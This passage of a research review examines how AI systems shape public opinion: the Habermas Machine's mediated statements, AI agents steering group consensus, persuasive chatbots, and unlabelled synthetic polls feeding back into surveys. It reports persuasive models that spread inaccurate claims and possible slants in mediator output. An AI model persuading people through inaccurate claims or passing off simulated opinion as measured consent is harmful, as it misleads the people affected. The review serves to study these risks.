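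Critiquing is probably not necessary for opinions to converge, although it may add to the effect. In the experiment with human mediators, nobody wrote critiques, yet opinions converged in a similar way when members preferred the mediator's statement. This evidence is weaker than a planned comparison would be, because the analysis was exploratory, it used only the rounds in which the human mediator's statement won, and members had also read a statement from the machine in those rounds. Tessler and colleagues infer that convergence may come from this style of mediation and not from anything peculiar to AI.

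The possibility that people followed the majority is harder to rule out. The opinion-sharing groups did not converge, even though their members could have worked out the majority view from the four opinions they were shown. But a paragraph that begins "we believe" makes the majority view much more obvious than four separate opinions do.

The researchers tested whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no significant relationship. The test does not justify their conclusion that any such movement came from what the statements said and not from mere exposure to the majority's position. A statement counted as majority-leaning if it fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. If four of a group's five members agree, the median member agrees too, so a statement could fall on the other side of the median and still show everyone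 that the group was in favour. The text measure also explained only about 41% of the variation in people's ratings of their own positions, and such noise makes a real relationship harder to detect.

There is some evidence that the statement's content influenced members' positions. The more strongly a member endorsed the final statement, the more closely that member's later position reflected the other members' original ones. The researchers think a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already moving toward the group's view will probably like the group's statement more.

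*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the system, reports a test that avoids this problem. The researchers sometimes based a statement on the opinions of only part of a group, without telling anyone. The excluded members were more likely to dissent. This shows that the opinions used to write a statement affect who endorses it, but not that the statement changes anyone's position on the issue.

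A statement can also contain ideas that no member suggested. The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them. None of the five participants had suggested this, and four of them ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. If a new idea like this persuades people, their views change because of an argument the model added, not because of other members' reasons or the majority's position. One session can't show how often that happens, and the researchers don't report a comparison between similar groups that received statements with and without such additions.

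People may also trust a statement more because a machine wrote it. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had generated the statements. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025), published in *Science* like the original study, argues that participants may have seen the system as objective because they misunderstood how many design choices, such as the ranking method, went into it. The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a similar point in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* and suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they believe a human wrote them. None of the three conditions in the table separates the effect of knowing that a machine wrote the statement from the effect of its wording.

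The study therefore gives good evidence that the whole procedure brings opinions closer together, but weaker evidence about which part is responsible. This matters for a consent proxy because, if people converge by trusting a system's description of what the group thinks, the model's first estimate of the group's view could determine where they end up. People who converge because a statement sets out good reasons they hadn't considered might have reached the same view another way.

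### A citizens' assembly and the question of a slant

Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the system on a more representative sample, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They took part in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Group agreement again rose significantly. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony and no time to learn about the issues.

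Every group in the assembly discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
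| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The whole analysis was exploratory, and after a strict correction for testing nine questions, only the shifts on prisons and asylum would remain statistically significant.

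On asylum and national pride, support began below 50% and ended above it. A council that held a vote on either question before the session might have got the opposite result an hour later.

If opinions shifted in the same direction across many groups, the language model may have been pushing people that way. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues calculated, for each group and question, the share of statements that leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. They then checked whether more people moved towards "agree" when that share was higher. The estimated relationship was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07) but not statistically significant. In the article's summary, they write that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

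The result is too uncertain to support such a firm statement. With that standard error, the true relationship could plausibly be zero or more than twice the estimate. The test also relies on differences between groups. If the model had slanted its statements on asylum by the same amount for every group, the groups' scores would have been too similar for the test to reveal much. A uniform slant is also the kind most likely to move every group in the same direction.

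A push towards "agree" can also favour either political side, depending on the statement. Agreeing with fewer prisoners and easier asylum is usually left-wing, while agreeing with more national pride is usually right-wing. Four of the five shifts went in a direction that most people would call left-wing, which is what a model with a left-wing slant would produce. People who hear both sides of an issue might also move that way for good reasons. Every group in the assembly used the Habermas Machine, so no comparison group discussed the same nine questions without it.

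The study did not measure how long the changes lasted. Participants rated their positions immediately before and after the discussions, and the researchers report no later survey. Members of the citizens' assembly came back in the following weeks, but to discuss other questions. An experiment that ends after an hour can't show whether people keep their new opinion, as in the town with memory, or return to their old one.

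### Objections to the experiment and its aims

Sætra argues that people who sit alone and exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. He sees deliberation as a social process in which people come to trust and understand each other, partly through friction. He objects that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not respect or empathy. Without those measures, nobody can tell whether the machine resolved a disagreement or only found wording that hid it.

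The designers have since replied to some of these criticisms. They report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, mostly felt they had affected the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This partly answers Sætra's objection, but people can change their minds under an influence they don't notice, so their answers aren't good evidence that they weren't influenced. The designers accept that private mediation lacks the trust and empathy of meeting in person, and they consider it an open question whether a group will stand by a proposal over the long term without that trust and empathy.

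They also propose showing people the reward model's predictions about them, so that they can correct mistakes. In the example with three candidate statements, member 3 could then have pointed out that they preferred B to A before the system discarded B. This would make the simulated election much easier to check. But it would also tell people how the model expects them to vote before they vote, which might influence them.

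Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, criticises the system for treating agreement as the goal and leaving people only to write and rate opinions. He also points out that a language model set the agenda. It generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed those that might provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. That was a reasonable precaution with paid volunteers, but it means the questions were chosen partly because people could discuss them calmly. Convergence might be weaker on the ones removed.

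Tessler and colleagues note in the original article that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, and that the group may still hold several views afterwards. If so, high predicted endorsement is weak evidence of consent to any particular rule. For example, everyone could endorse the statement "we agree that prisons are overcrowded but disagree about shorter sentences" even if half the group rejects shorter sentences.

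The voting rule has a related weakness in that it gives all members equal weight, including those the decision would barely affect. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise this objection in an online reply, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Contractualist theories usually give more weight to one person's serious objection than to a mild preference held by several others, but a ranking records only the order of a person's preferences, not how much is at stake for them.

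In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik argue that anyone who wants to prevent democratic erosion must pay equal attention to political institutions, electoral rules and what elites do, as Ball reports in *Can science save democracy*. Their argument limits what can be concluded from the experiment, though it doesn't dispute the measurements, because participants had no power to make a decision and nothing to lose from one. People who knew that a statement would become law might read it more critically, or misstate their opinions to influence it. The system's designers say that it assumes people are sincere.

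The designers also have in mind groups much larger than five. They suggest that newer models could take in hundreds or thousands of opinions at once, but warn that simply maximizing endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements. A reward model would easily predict how people respond to such statements, since few people object to them, but the statements would reveal little about which rules people accept.

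### Work since 2024

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication by October 2026, so estimates of the effect on opinions still depend on one laboratory's data from 2023. The researchers did register their sample sizes and main analyses in advance and release their data, and the convergence appeared in four separate samples.

Related methods have had some success outside the laboratory. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Bakker, one of the designers of the Habermas Machine, worked on it. The process combined language models with repeated rounds of voting to produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with. However, the participants already worked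 for peace, and agreement with a finished statement doesn't show whether the process changed anyone's opinion.

Other researchers have built on the idea of the simulated election. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that systems like the Habermas Machine speed up the work of the mediator but not that of the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would extend simulation to the steps people carried out themselves in the 2023 experiments, including the votes that could correct the reward model.

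Later experiments also show why the opinion-sharing groups mattered to the original result. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), individual opinions changed about as much in the control group as in the group that had reflected with an AI beforehand.

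## Experiments with AI participants and persuasive assistants

The Habermas Machine influenced people by writing statements on a group's behalf. Language models can also join a group as ordinary members or talk to one person at a time. Several experiments measure their influence in these roles, and two contacted participants again weeks or months later to see how much of it remained.

### Agents as members of a group

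Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people play a game in groups with AI agents, which were language models acting as players. All 24 players in a group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and described it in one sentence. Each player then saw a randomly chosen partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. After 40 rounds with changing partners, the researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions had become.

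| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, while larger numbers seemed to hinder agreement until they formed a clear majority. Agreement peaked with 3 agents and again with 18, but on different kinds of description. Players settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and listed triangles and squares with 18.

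Chen and colleagues traced the ideas that lasted into the final rounds back to whoever had used them in the first three rounds after they appeared. When agents made up 75% of participants, only agents had used these ideas in those early rounds, so the agents completely determined the content of the agreement. Agents were already influential at lower shares. When they made up one-third or more of participants, people moved towards the agents' original descriptions more than the agents moved towards the people's.

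All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so they started with very similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. The payments gave people a reason to learn how the agents describe things, because a person in a group with 18 agents can expect an agent as partner in 18 of every 23 rounds. Eighteen people who had agreed on a description beforehand might have had the same effect, but the experiment doesn't test this.

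When the researchers told agents that made up a third of a group to stick to their own wording, the agents' influence on ideas rose relative to their influence on wording, but the group's final similarity fell by about 10%. A smaller, less consistent model had much less influence, and the group's similarity rose to 0.73.

People in the group with the most agents also agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it. Developers of a consent proxy could easily misread this kind of convergence as approval.

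These results are suggestive at best. Judging by the number of participants, there appears to have been only one group at each share, so a single unusual group could have produced any rise or fall in the table. The result at 75% comes from six people. Participants also had little reason to defend a view about a tangram, whereas someone who objects to a rule about their own files has something to lose by giving in and isn't paid to match a stranger.

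Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied something closer to real opinions. Each of their 127 participants discussed a factual claim and a question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant from the start. In another, one agent disagreed throughout. In the third, one agent disagreed at first, and the other two later joined it, one after the other.

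On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant from the start. The difference from the condition in which agents switched gradually was 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is medium to large for this kind of experiment. Participants also became more confident sooner when all the agents disagreed from the start, whereas gradual switching raised confidence later, possibly because participants saw each agent's change of position as new evidence.

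Changes were smaller and less consistent on value questions. This matters for consent because accepting a rule usually depends on values as well as facts. A group of agents might be better at convincing people that a rule will work than that it is fair.

Some participants moved away from the agents' views. They found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected them of coordinating, and became more certain of their original view. Lee and Lee measured opinion change partly without regard to direction, so their figures include some of this resistance. They also had no control group that answered the questions again without any agents.

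### What a control group changes

People often give a different answer when asked the same question twice, and *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* shows how much this can matter. In its experiment, 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed a policy question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and how an opponent might think, others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

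| Average change on a seven-point scale | Chatbot | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Even among people who watched the video, answers changed by an average of 0.24 points, and 17% gave a different answer afterwards. The chatbot itself therefore accounted for about 0.18 points of change before the discussion, less than half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

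The discussion then removed the difference. People in the control group changed their minds more while talking to each other than people who had used the chatbot, by 0.70 points compared with 0.55. The chatbot seems mainly to have brought forward changes that would have happened anyway. (The figures for the two stages add up to more than the total because some people moved one way and then back.)

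The chatbot didn't push opinion in a particular direction either. Over the whole experiment, average support fell by about a third of a point for both facial recognition and work requirements in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. But the direction of change was no different in the control group. Without that group, researchers might have concluded that the chatbot turned people against both policies.

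This is good evidence that AI can take part in forming opinions without changing where they end up. But the chatbot was designed to be neutral, and its users went straight on to talk to two other people. Someone who reads a consent proxy's report alone may not discuss it with anyone afterwards. A chatbot that favoured one side might also have shifted opinions in a way that the discussion did not reverse.

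Konya, Schirch and colleagues made no comparison of this kind in an earlier project, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Americans answered open questions online and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 turned the answers that had support across demographic groups into draft clauses, which experts and members of the public then helped to revise. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks and $10,000 to develop, and between 75% and 81% of the public supported it in a final survey of about 1,000 people.

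In that last stage, participants said whether they supported the guidelines as a whole, judged each clause, and then gave their overall view again. Support rose all three times. Konya and colleagues regard this as basic evidence that participants had deliberated and updated their views.

Participants may have changed their minds, but the increase in support has other possible explanations. People who have just approved most of the clauses may feel they ought to approve the whole. Some may have wanted to please the organisers, and others may have read the guidelines properly only the second time. About one in ten participants in each dialogue dropped out, and if these were mostly opponents, support could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

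A control group that answered twice, with an unrelated task in between, would show how much support rises from repetition alone. To measure what the AI contributed, the researchers would also need a group that judged clauses drafted entirely by people, because everyone outside the control group would have read clauses that GPT-4 helped write. The study does show that the final guidelines were popular, which was its main purpose.

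### Persuading one person at a time

An assistant can influence people while helping them with something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Such influence could reach people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

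Most later experiments have studied open persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

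In the average condition, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it rose by 15.2 points. Part of the effect came from the conversational format, since a 200-word message from GPT-4o raised agreement by only about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. A published consensus statement is more like the message than a conversation.

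In one test, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points on average to that of commercial ones. The Habermas Machine, a consent proxy, also selects texts by predicted response, although it predicts endorsement of a statement rather than a change of mind. The gain in the test was modest for a system trained specifically to persuade, and a system that selects for endorsement might add less.

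Giving the model information about a participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, increased its persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. There is little evidence so far that detailed profiles make AI much more persuasive, though they may make a digital twin more accurate.

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but the claims were often less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

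Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well people and AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 persuaded participants on ten issues of British policy. Relative to a control conversation on a neutral subject, ordinary members of the public changed participants' agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13.

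Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader. For consent, these figures are more useful than the averages because they count people who changed sides.

The debaters then got eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at the speed of a human typist, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI.

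Speed and volume therefore seem to explain most of the advantage. But the restriction changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of claims alone was responsible. A council that publishes a single percentage and a short explanation gives up most of this advantage, whatever its cause.

The influence extended to donations. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

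### How long the effects last, and whether labels help

The 2025 experiments included a follow-up survey one month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the newer experiments, and 2,782 of them answered the policy questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up on donations, about four and a half months after those conversations, detected no effect from either.

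About a seventh of the AI models' effect on policy opinions remained at the follow-up, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and not everyone took part. After they adjusted for differences between those who returned and those who didn't, the AI models still had an advantage over people.

The two follow-ups suggest that the effect probably fades quickly in the first weeks and much more slowly after that. If it faded at a constant rate, with 40% surviving each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different, but it fits neither extreme in the example of the town with and without memory. Most people seem to return most of the way to their earlier opinion, while a small part of the change lasts.

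On the evidence so far, labelling messages as AI-generated is a weak defence against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive, but they did not test this themselves, since they never told participants whether their partner was human.

People would also find it hard to act on a warning that an assistant may be wrong. Participants in the 2026 experiments were almost as likely to suspect a partner of lying when its claims were accurate as when they weren't. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

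In the tangram game, people said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI agent had written it. That suggests labels could have some effect. But people judged for themselves which partners were agents, and may have assumed that AI had written the descriptions they disliked. The resistance also disappeared in the group where agents were the majority. None of this tests a specific warning, such as a notice that an assistant favours one side of the question or that a consent proxy's figure is only a prediction.

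### From the laboratory to a deployed system

The table brings together the main experiments and the latest point at which each one measured its effect.

| Experiment | Design | Outcome | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Groups of 24 with different shares of agents | Description of a shape | Agents supplied all the lasting ideas at 75% | Measured only during the game |
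| Lee and Lee | Three agents per person, no group without agents | Opinions on facts and values | Largest when all agents disagreed on a factual claim | Measured only during the session |
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Chatbot before a discussion, with a control group | Size of opinion change, seven-point scale | 0.18 points more than the control group | Gone after the discussion |
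| Konya and colleagues | Before and after, no control group | Support for guidelines | Rose each time, cause unclear | Measured only during the session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Persuasive conversation, with a control group | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Persuasive conversation, with a control group | Agreement, 0 to 100 | About 13 points | 1.9 points left after a median of ten months |
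| The same, donations | Persuasive conversation, with a control group | Share of £1 given away | 21 pence | Not detectable after four and a half months |

These effects are not estimates of what a deployed system would do to public opinion. The largest ones come from people who agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, whereas most residents of a town will never talk to an AI system about a particular local rule. If 5% of residents do, and the conversation raises their agreement with the rule by 10 points, average agreement across the town rises by half a point. If 40% of that remains a month later, the lasting change is 0.2 points, far too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

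If half the town uses the same assistant, the immediate change is 5 points. Differences in reach can therefore matter much more than the differences between models that the experiments measured. Reach is hard to predict. Few people may want a 14-minute political argument, the typical length in the 2026 experiments. But participants in 2025 stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could leave after two and still get their basic payment. Hundreds of millions of people also use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics.

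The persuasion experiments also lacked competition, since nobody argued for the other side during the conversation. Outside the experiments, people hear from family, newspapers and campaigners, and perhaps from another chatbot with the opposite instructions. The discussion groups give some idea of what can happen then, since talking to other people was enough to remove the difference a neutral chatbot had made. But competition can't cancel an influence if all the popular assistants lean the same way, or if the rule is so obscure that nobody else talks about it.

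The effect of a single conversation fades, but people can have many conversations. If each new one restores what has faded, an effect that looks temporary in an experiment could last as long as people keep using the system, or even grow. People might instead get used to the arguments and stop responding to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

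The average effect of 9.4 points in the persuasion experiments cannot be converted into a value for the influence parameter in the theory of performative prediction. In that theory, a published figure stops moving support once support reaches it, but a chatbot instructed to argue for a rule will keep arguing even when support is at 60% or 80%.

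## Evidence on whether the feedback loop closes

In a self-confirming feedback loop, a prediction moves opinion towards itself, and someone then counts the changed opinion as evidence for the prediction. A consent proxy can start such a loop only if people see the model's account of what the public thinks and move towards it. Their new opinions then have to enter the model's training data or a survey that its developers use to check its accuracy. A published figure can mislead people about public opinion without meeting these conditions.

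### Simulated opinion in the news

Synthetic polls, which report the answers of simulated respondents, already reach the public, sometimes without a label. On 19 March 2026, the American news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal health centre. It cited new findings that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The findings came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI and had not interviewed anybody, but the article did not originally mention this. Axios later added a description of Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change.

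The majority was also very small. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a summary of the results, puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. Pew's digital twins were wrong by 12 points on average. Aaru uses a different system, but if its error were a quarter as large, the true figures could be below 50%.

According to the same summary, nearly 60% of respondents had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. Since the respondents were simulated, this is a prediction of how many people would report such an experience. A note at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals and claims that Aaru's approach is not subject to bias. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's site about polls and forecasts, calls that claim "frankly preposterous".

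Heartland Forward also used the simulation as evidence of public backing. Its president said in *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* that "it's clear now the public is ready for action". This comes close to using a consent proxy, because a prediction of support replaces asking people. At the end of March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported another simulated figure, that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, and attributed it to the nonprofit.

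Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht criticised the first article in the *New York Times*. Their essay, reprinted in The Straits Times as *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*, argues that nobody can truthfully use an AI survey to report what a majority of people think. The prediction could still be right, but Axios' first readers had no way of knowing it was a prediction, so they had no reason to trust it less than an ordinary poll.

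In July, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported on a national poll for the same campaign, in which nearly eight in ten voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who championed maternal health reform. This does not clearly confirm the simulation, because the poll used a different question and the simulated figures had already been public for four months. Those figures probably had no measurable effect on national opinion, since few voters will have seen them. It would be much harder to assume no effect in a small town where the council had announced a simulated figure to every household.

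Some polls combine human and AI respondents. Silver Bulletin describes one from the Public Sentiment Institute that added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. If the agents were 12 points too favourable to a policy and all respondents were weighted equally, the combined result would be almost 3 points too high, even if the human sample had no error.

The poll-averaging site FiftyPlusOne (50+1) excludes synthetic polls, including mixtures like this. Its *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains that a poll measures opinion by asking people, whereas a simulation predicts what they would say. The site also argues that an average of several polls is more reliable than a single poll because pollsters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Simulations often draw on the same sources, so they tend to share their mistakes, and increasing the number of simulated respondents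 from 500 to 50,000 adds no new information about the public.

Those sources sometimes include earlier polls. FiftyPlusOne warns that if synthetic data draw on polls and polls draw on synthetic data, they form a feedback loop in which actual public opinion gets lost. This loop can form without anyone changing their mind. Suppose four ordinary polls show support for a rule at 50% and a simulation shows it at 60%. The average of all five is 52%, and a model trained on that average treats part of the simulation's error as evidence about the public.

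People can also encounter a model's prediction without seeing a number. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries that political leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect its answer back to the public. It's hard to know how often this happens. A Democratic pollster told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns are using simulated voters, they are keeping it very quiet.

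### Whether published figures move people

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people shown a synthetic poll shift their opinions towards its results. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which participants saw what they believed were ordinary polls.

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, the researchers showed participants a random figure between 20% and 80% for each policy, and told them it was the percentage of Americans who supported the policy according to the best available polls. Participants then rated their own support again, and learned the true figures at the end.

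Raising the stated figure from 20% to 80% raised participants' own support by about 8 points on average. The effect differed considerably between policies.

| Policy | Effect of raising the stated figure from 20% to 80% | Difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans | Participants who started at about 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 points | 4 points | 20% |
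| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 26 points | 14% |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | 20 points | 15% |

Only the effect on free trade was statistically significant by itself. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that people were easier to move on this subject because it didn't divide them by party and many had no firm view. Their estimates for individuals fit this explanation, since raising the stated figure from 20% to 80% added about 19 points for someone who started at exactly 50 but made almost no difference for someone who started at 0 or 100. An unfamiliar rule, such as what an AI agent may do with a shared file, probably has more in common with free trade than with the other two policies.

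Unlike the persuasion experiments, this one gives a rough value for the influence parameter in the town example, because participants read only a figure and no arguments. An 8.1-point effect for a 60-point difference implies an influence of 0.135, with a range of about 0.06 to 0.21 given the study's margin of error. In the example, the first publication raised support by 2 points at an assumed influence of 0.2, and it would raise support by 1.4 points at 0.135.

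That value is the effect on someone who has just read the figure. Rothschild and Malhotra did not measure whether the effect lasted, and they told each participant about each policy only once. Every group saw a figure, so they compared high figures with low ones and did not test the effect of publishing a figure against publishing none.

Later experiments disagree on how much polls matter. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. Seeing polls raised votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. Dahlgaard et al., in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior*, also found bandwagon behaviour, but no evidence that the effect of polls differed between social groups. Toff (2018), in *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, presents further evidence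 that news reports of the public's policy preferences can be self-reinforcing, depending on the circumstances.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Off the fence onto the bandwagon*, tested 23,421 Dutch voters with real poll results from the previous weeks. Seeing the results alone did not change how people intended to vote, but emphasising a party's growth in the polls increased its support. Undecided voters were no easier to move than others, which doesn't fit the pattern Rothschild and Malhotra found. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because choosing a party is different from judging a policy. If the Dutch result also holds for policies, a council might influence residents more by announcing that support for a rule has "risen to 60%" than by announcing that it is 60%.

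A poll can change many people's minds and still have an average effect near zero if about as many people join the majority as react against it. A consent proxy could therefore appear to have no influence while changing who accepts the rule.

Telling people that a poll is skewed may not be enough to protect them from it. In *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues (2022) held repeated elections between two imaginary candidates with 375 participants, who voted in groups of fifteen. In each group, seven voters knew how good the candidates were and eight did not. Before each election, the researchers took five small polls of the group. Some groups saw only the two polls most favourable to one candidate, K.

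| Comparison | Increase in K's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| The two polls most favourable to K, compared with all five | 16 points |
| The two polls most favourable to K, compared with two random polls | 8.6 points |
| The two polls most favourable to K, with a warning about how they were chosen, compared with all five | 6.1 points |

Participants saw the real result after every election, so they had many chances to notice that the polls overstated K's support, but the effect persisted over 18 rounds. Some of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that voters who knew about the selection would turn against K, but this did not happen.

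Voters in this experiment had good reason to pay attention to polls, which contained information about the candidates' quality that they couldn't get elsewhere. Residents who already understand a local rule have less to learn from a published percentage. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that labeling the figure as a prediction that may be too high would cancel its influence.

### A chain of polls

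Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, tested whether a poll's influence can grow through later polls. They asked members of a Norwegian survey panel whether Norway should accept more Syrian refugees and whether measles vaccination should be compulsory. The first poll contained only 10 to 15 answers, which made it likely to be wrong. A second group saw its result while answering the same question, a third group saw the second group's result, and so on. Each time, a control group answered without seeing a poll.

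In the first poll on refugees, 40% were in favour. Support was 52% among people who saw that result and 61% among those who then saw the 52% figure, but the control groups' answers were not significantly different. The researchers also found no significant effect on opinion about vaccination, where support had little room to rise because it was already 93% in the first poll.

The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that there is little reason to fear that polls become self-fulfilling prophecies. Each round had about 425 people, divided between those who saw a poll and those who didn't. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance would often produce a difference of 5 points in the share agreeing. If polls had the influence Rothschild and Malhotra measured, 0.135, the first refugee poll would have shifted opinion by only about 2 points, and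 the experiment could easily have missed that.

The design also made a growing effect unlikely. Every round used new people, and every poll after the first accurately reported the previous group's answers. This closely resembles the town without memory whose developers retrain the model perfectly, where an initial error soon disappears. With an influence of 0.135, a first poll that was 10 points too high would raise support by 1.4 points in the next group and by 0.2 points in the one after that. The loop is more dangerous when the same people repeatedly see an overstated figure, and Arnesen and colleagues did not test that case.

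There were some signs that people had paid attention to the polls. On both subjects, people who saw a poll were over 25% less likely to choose "neither agree nor disagree". On vaccination, they also raised their estimates of how many others were in favour, and this seems to have made their own views slightly more favourable. The drop in neutral answers could matter for consent even if the balance of opinion stays the same, because people with no view may start to count as supporters or opponents.

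### How opinion gets back to the model

If developers check a consent proxy against surveys, its predictions feed back into the survey data almost automatically, because any survey they run after publishing a prediction may include people who have seen it. Surveys can also contain AI-written answers. Silver Bulletin warns that AI agents can pose as respondents in online surveys, and reports conflicting evidence on how common they are and how well pollsters' checks keep them out. If agents using a model similar to the proxy's answered part of a survey, the proxy would match the survey better than it matched the public.

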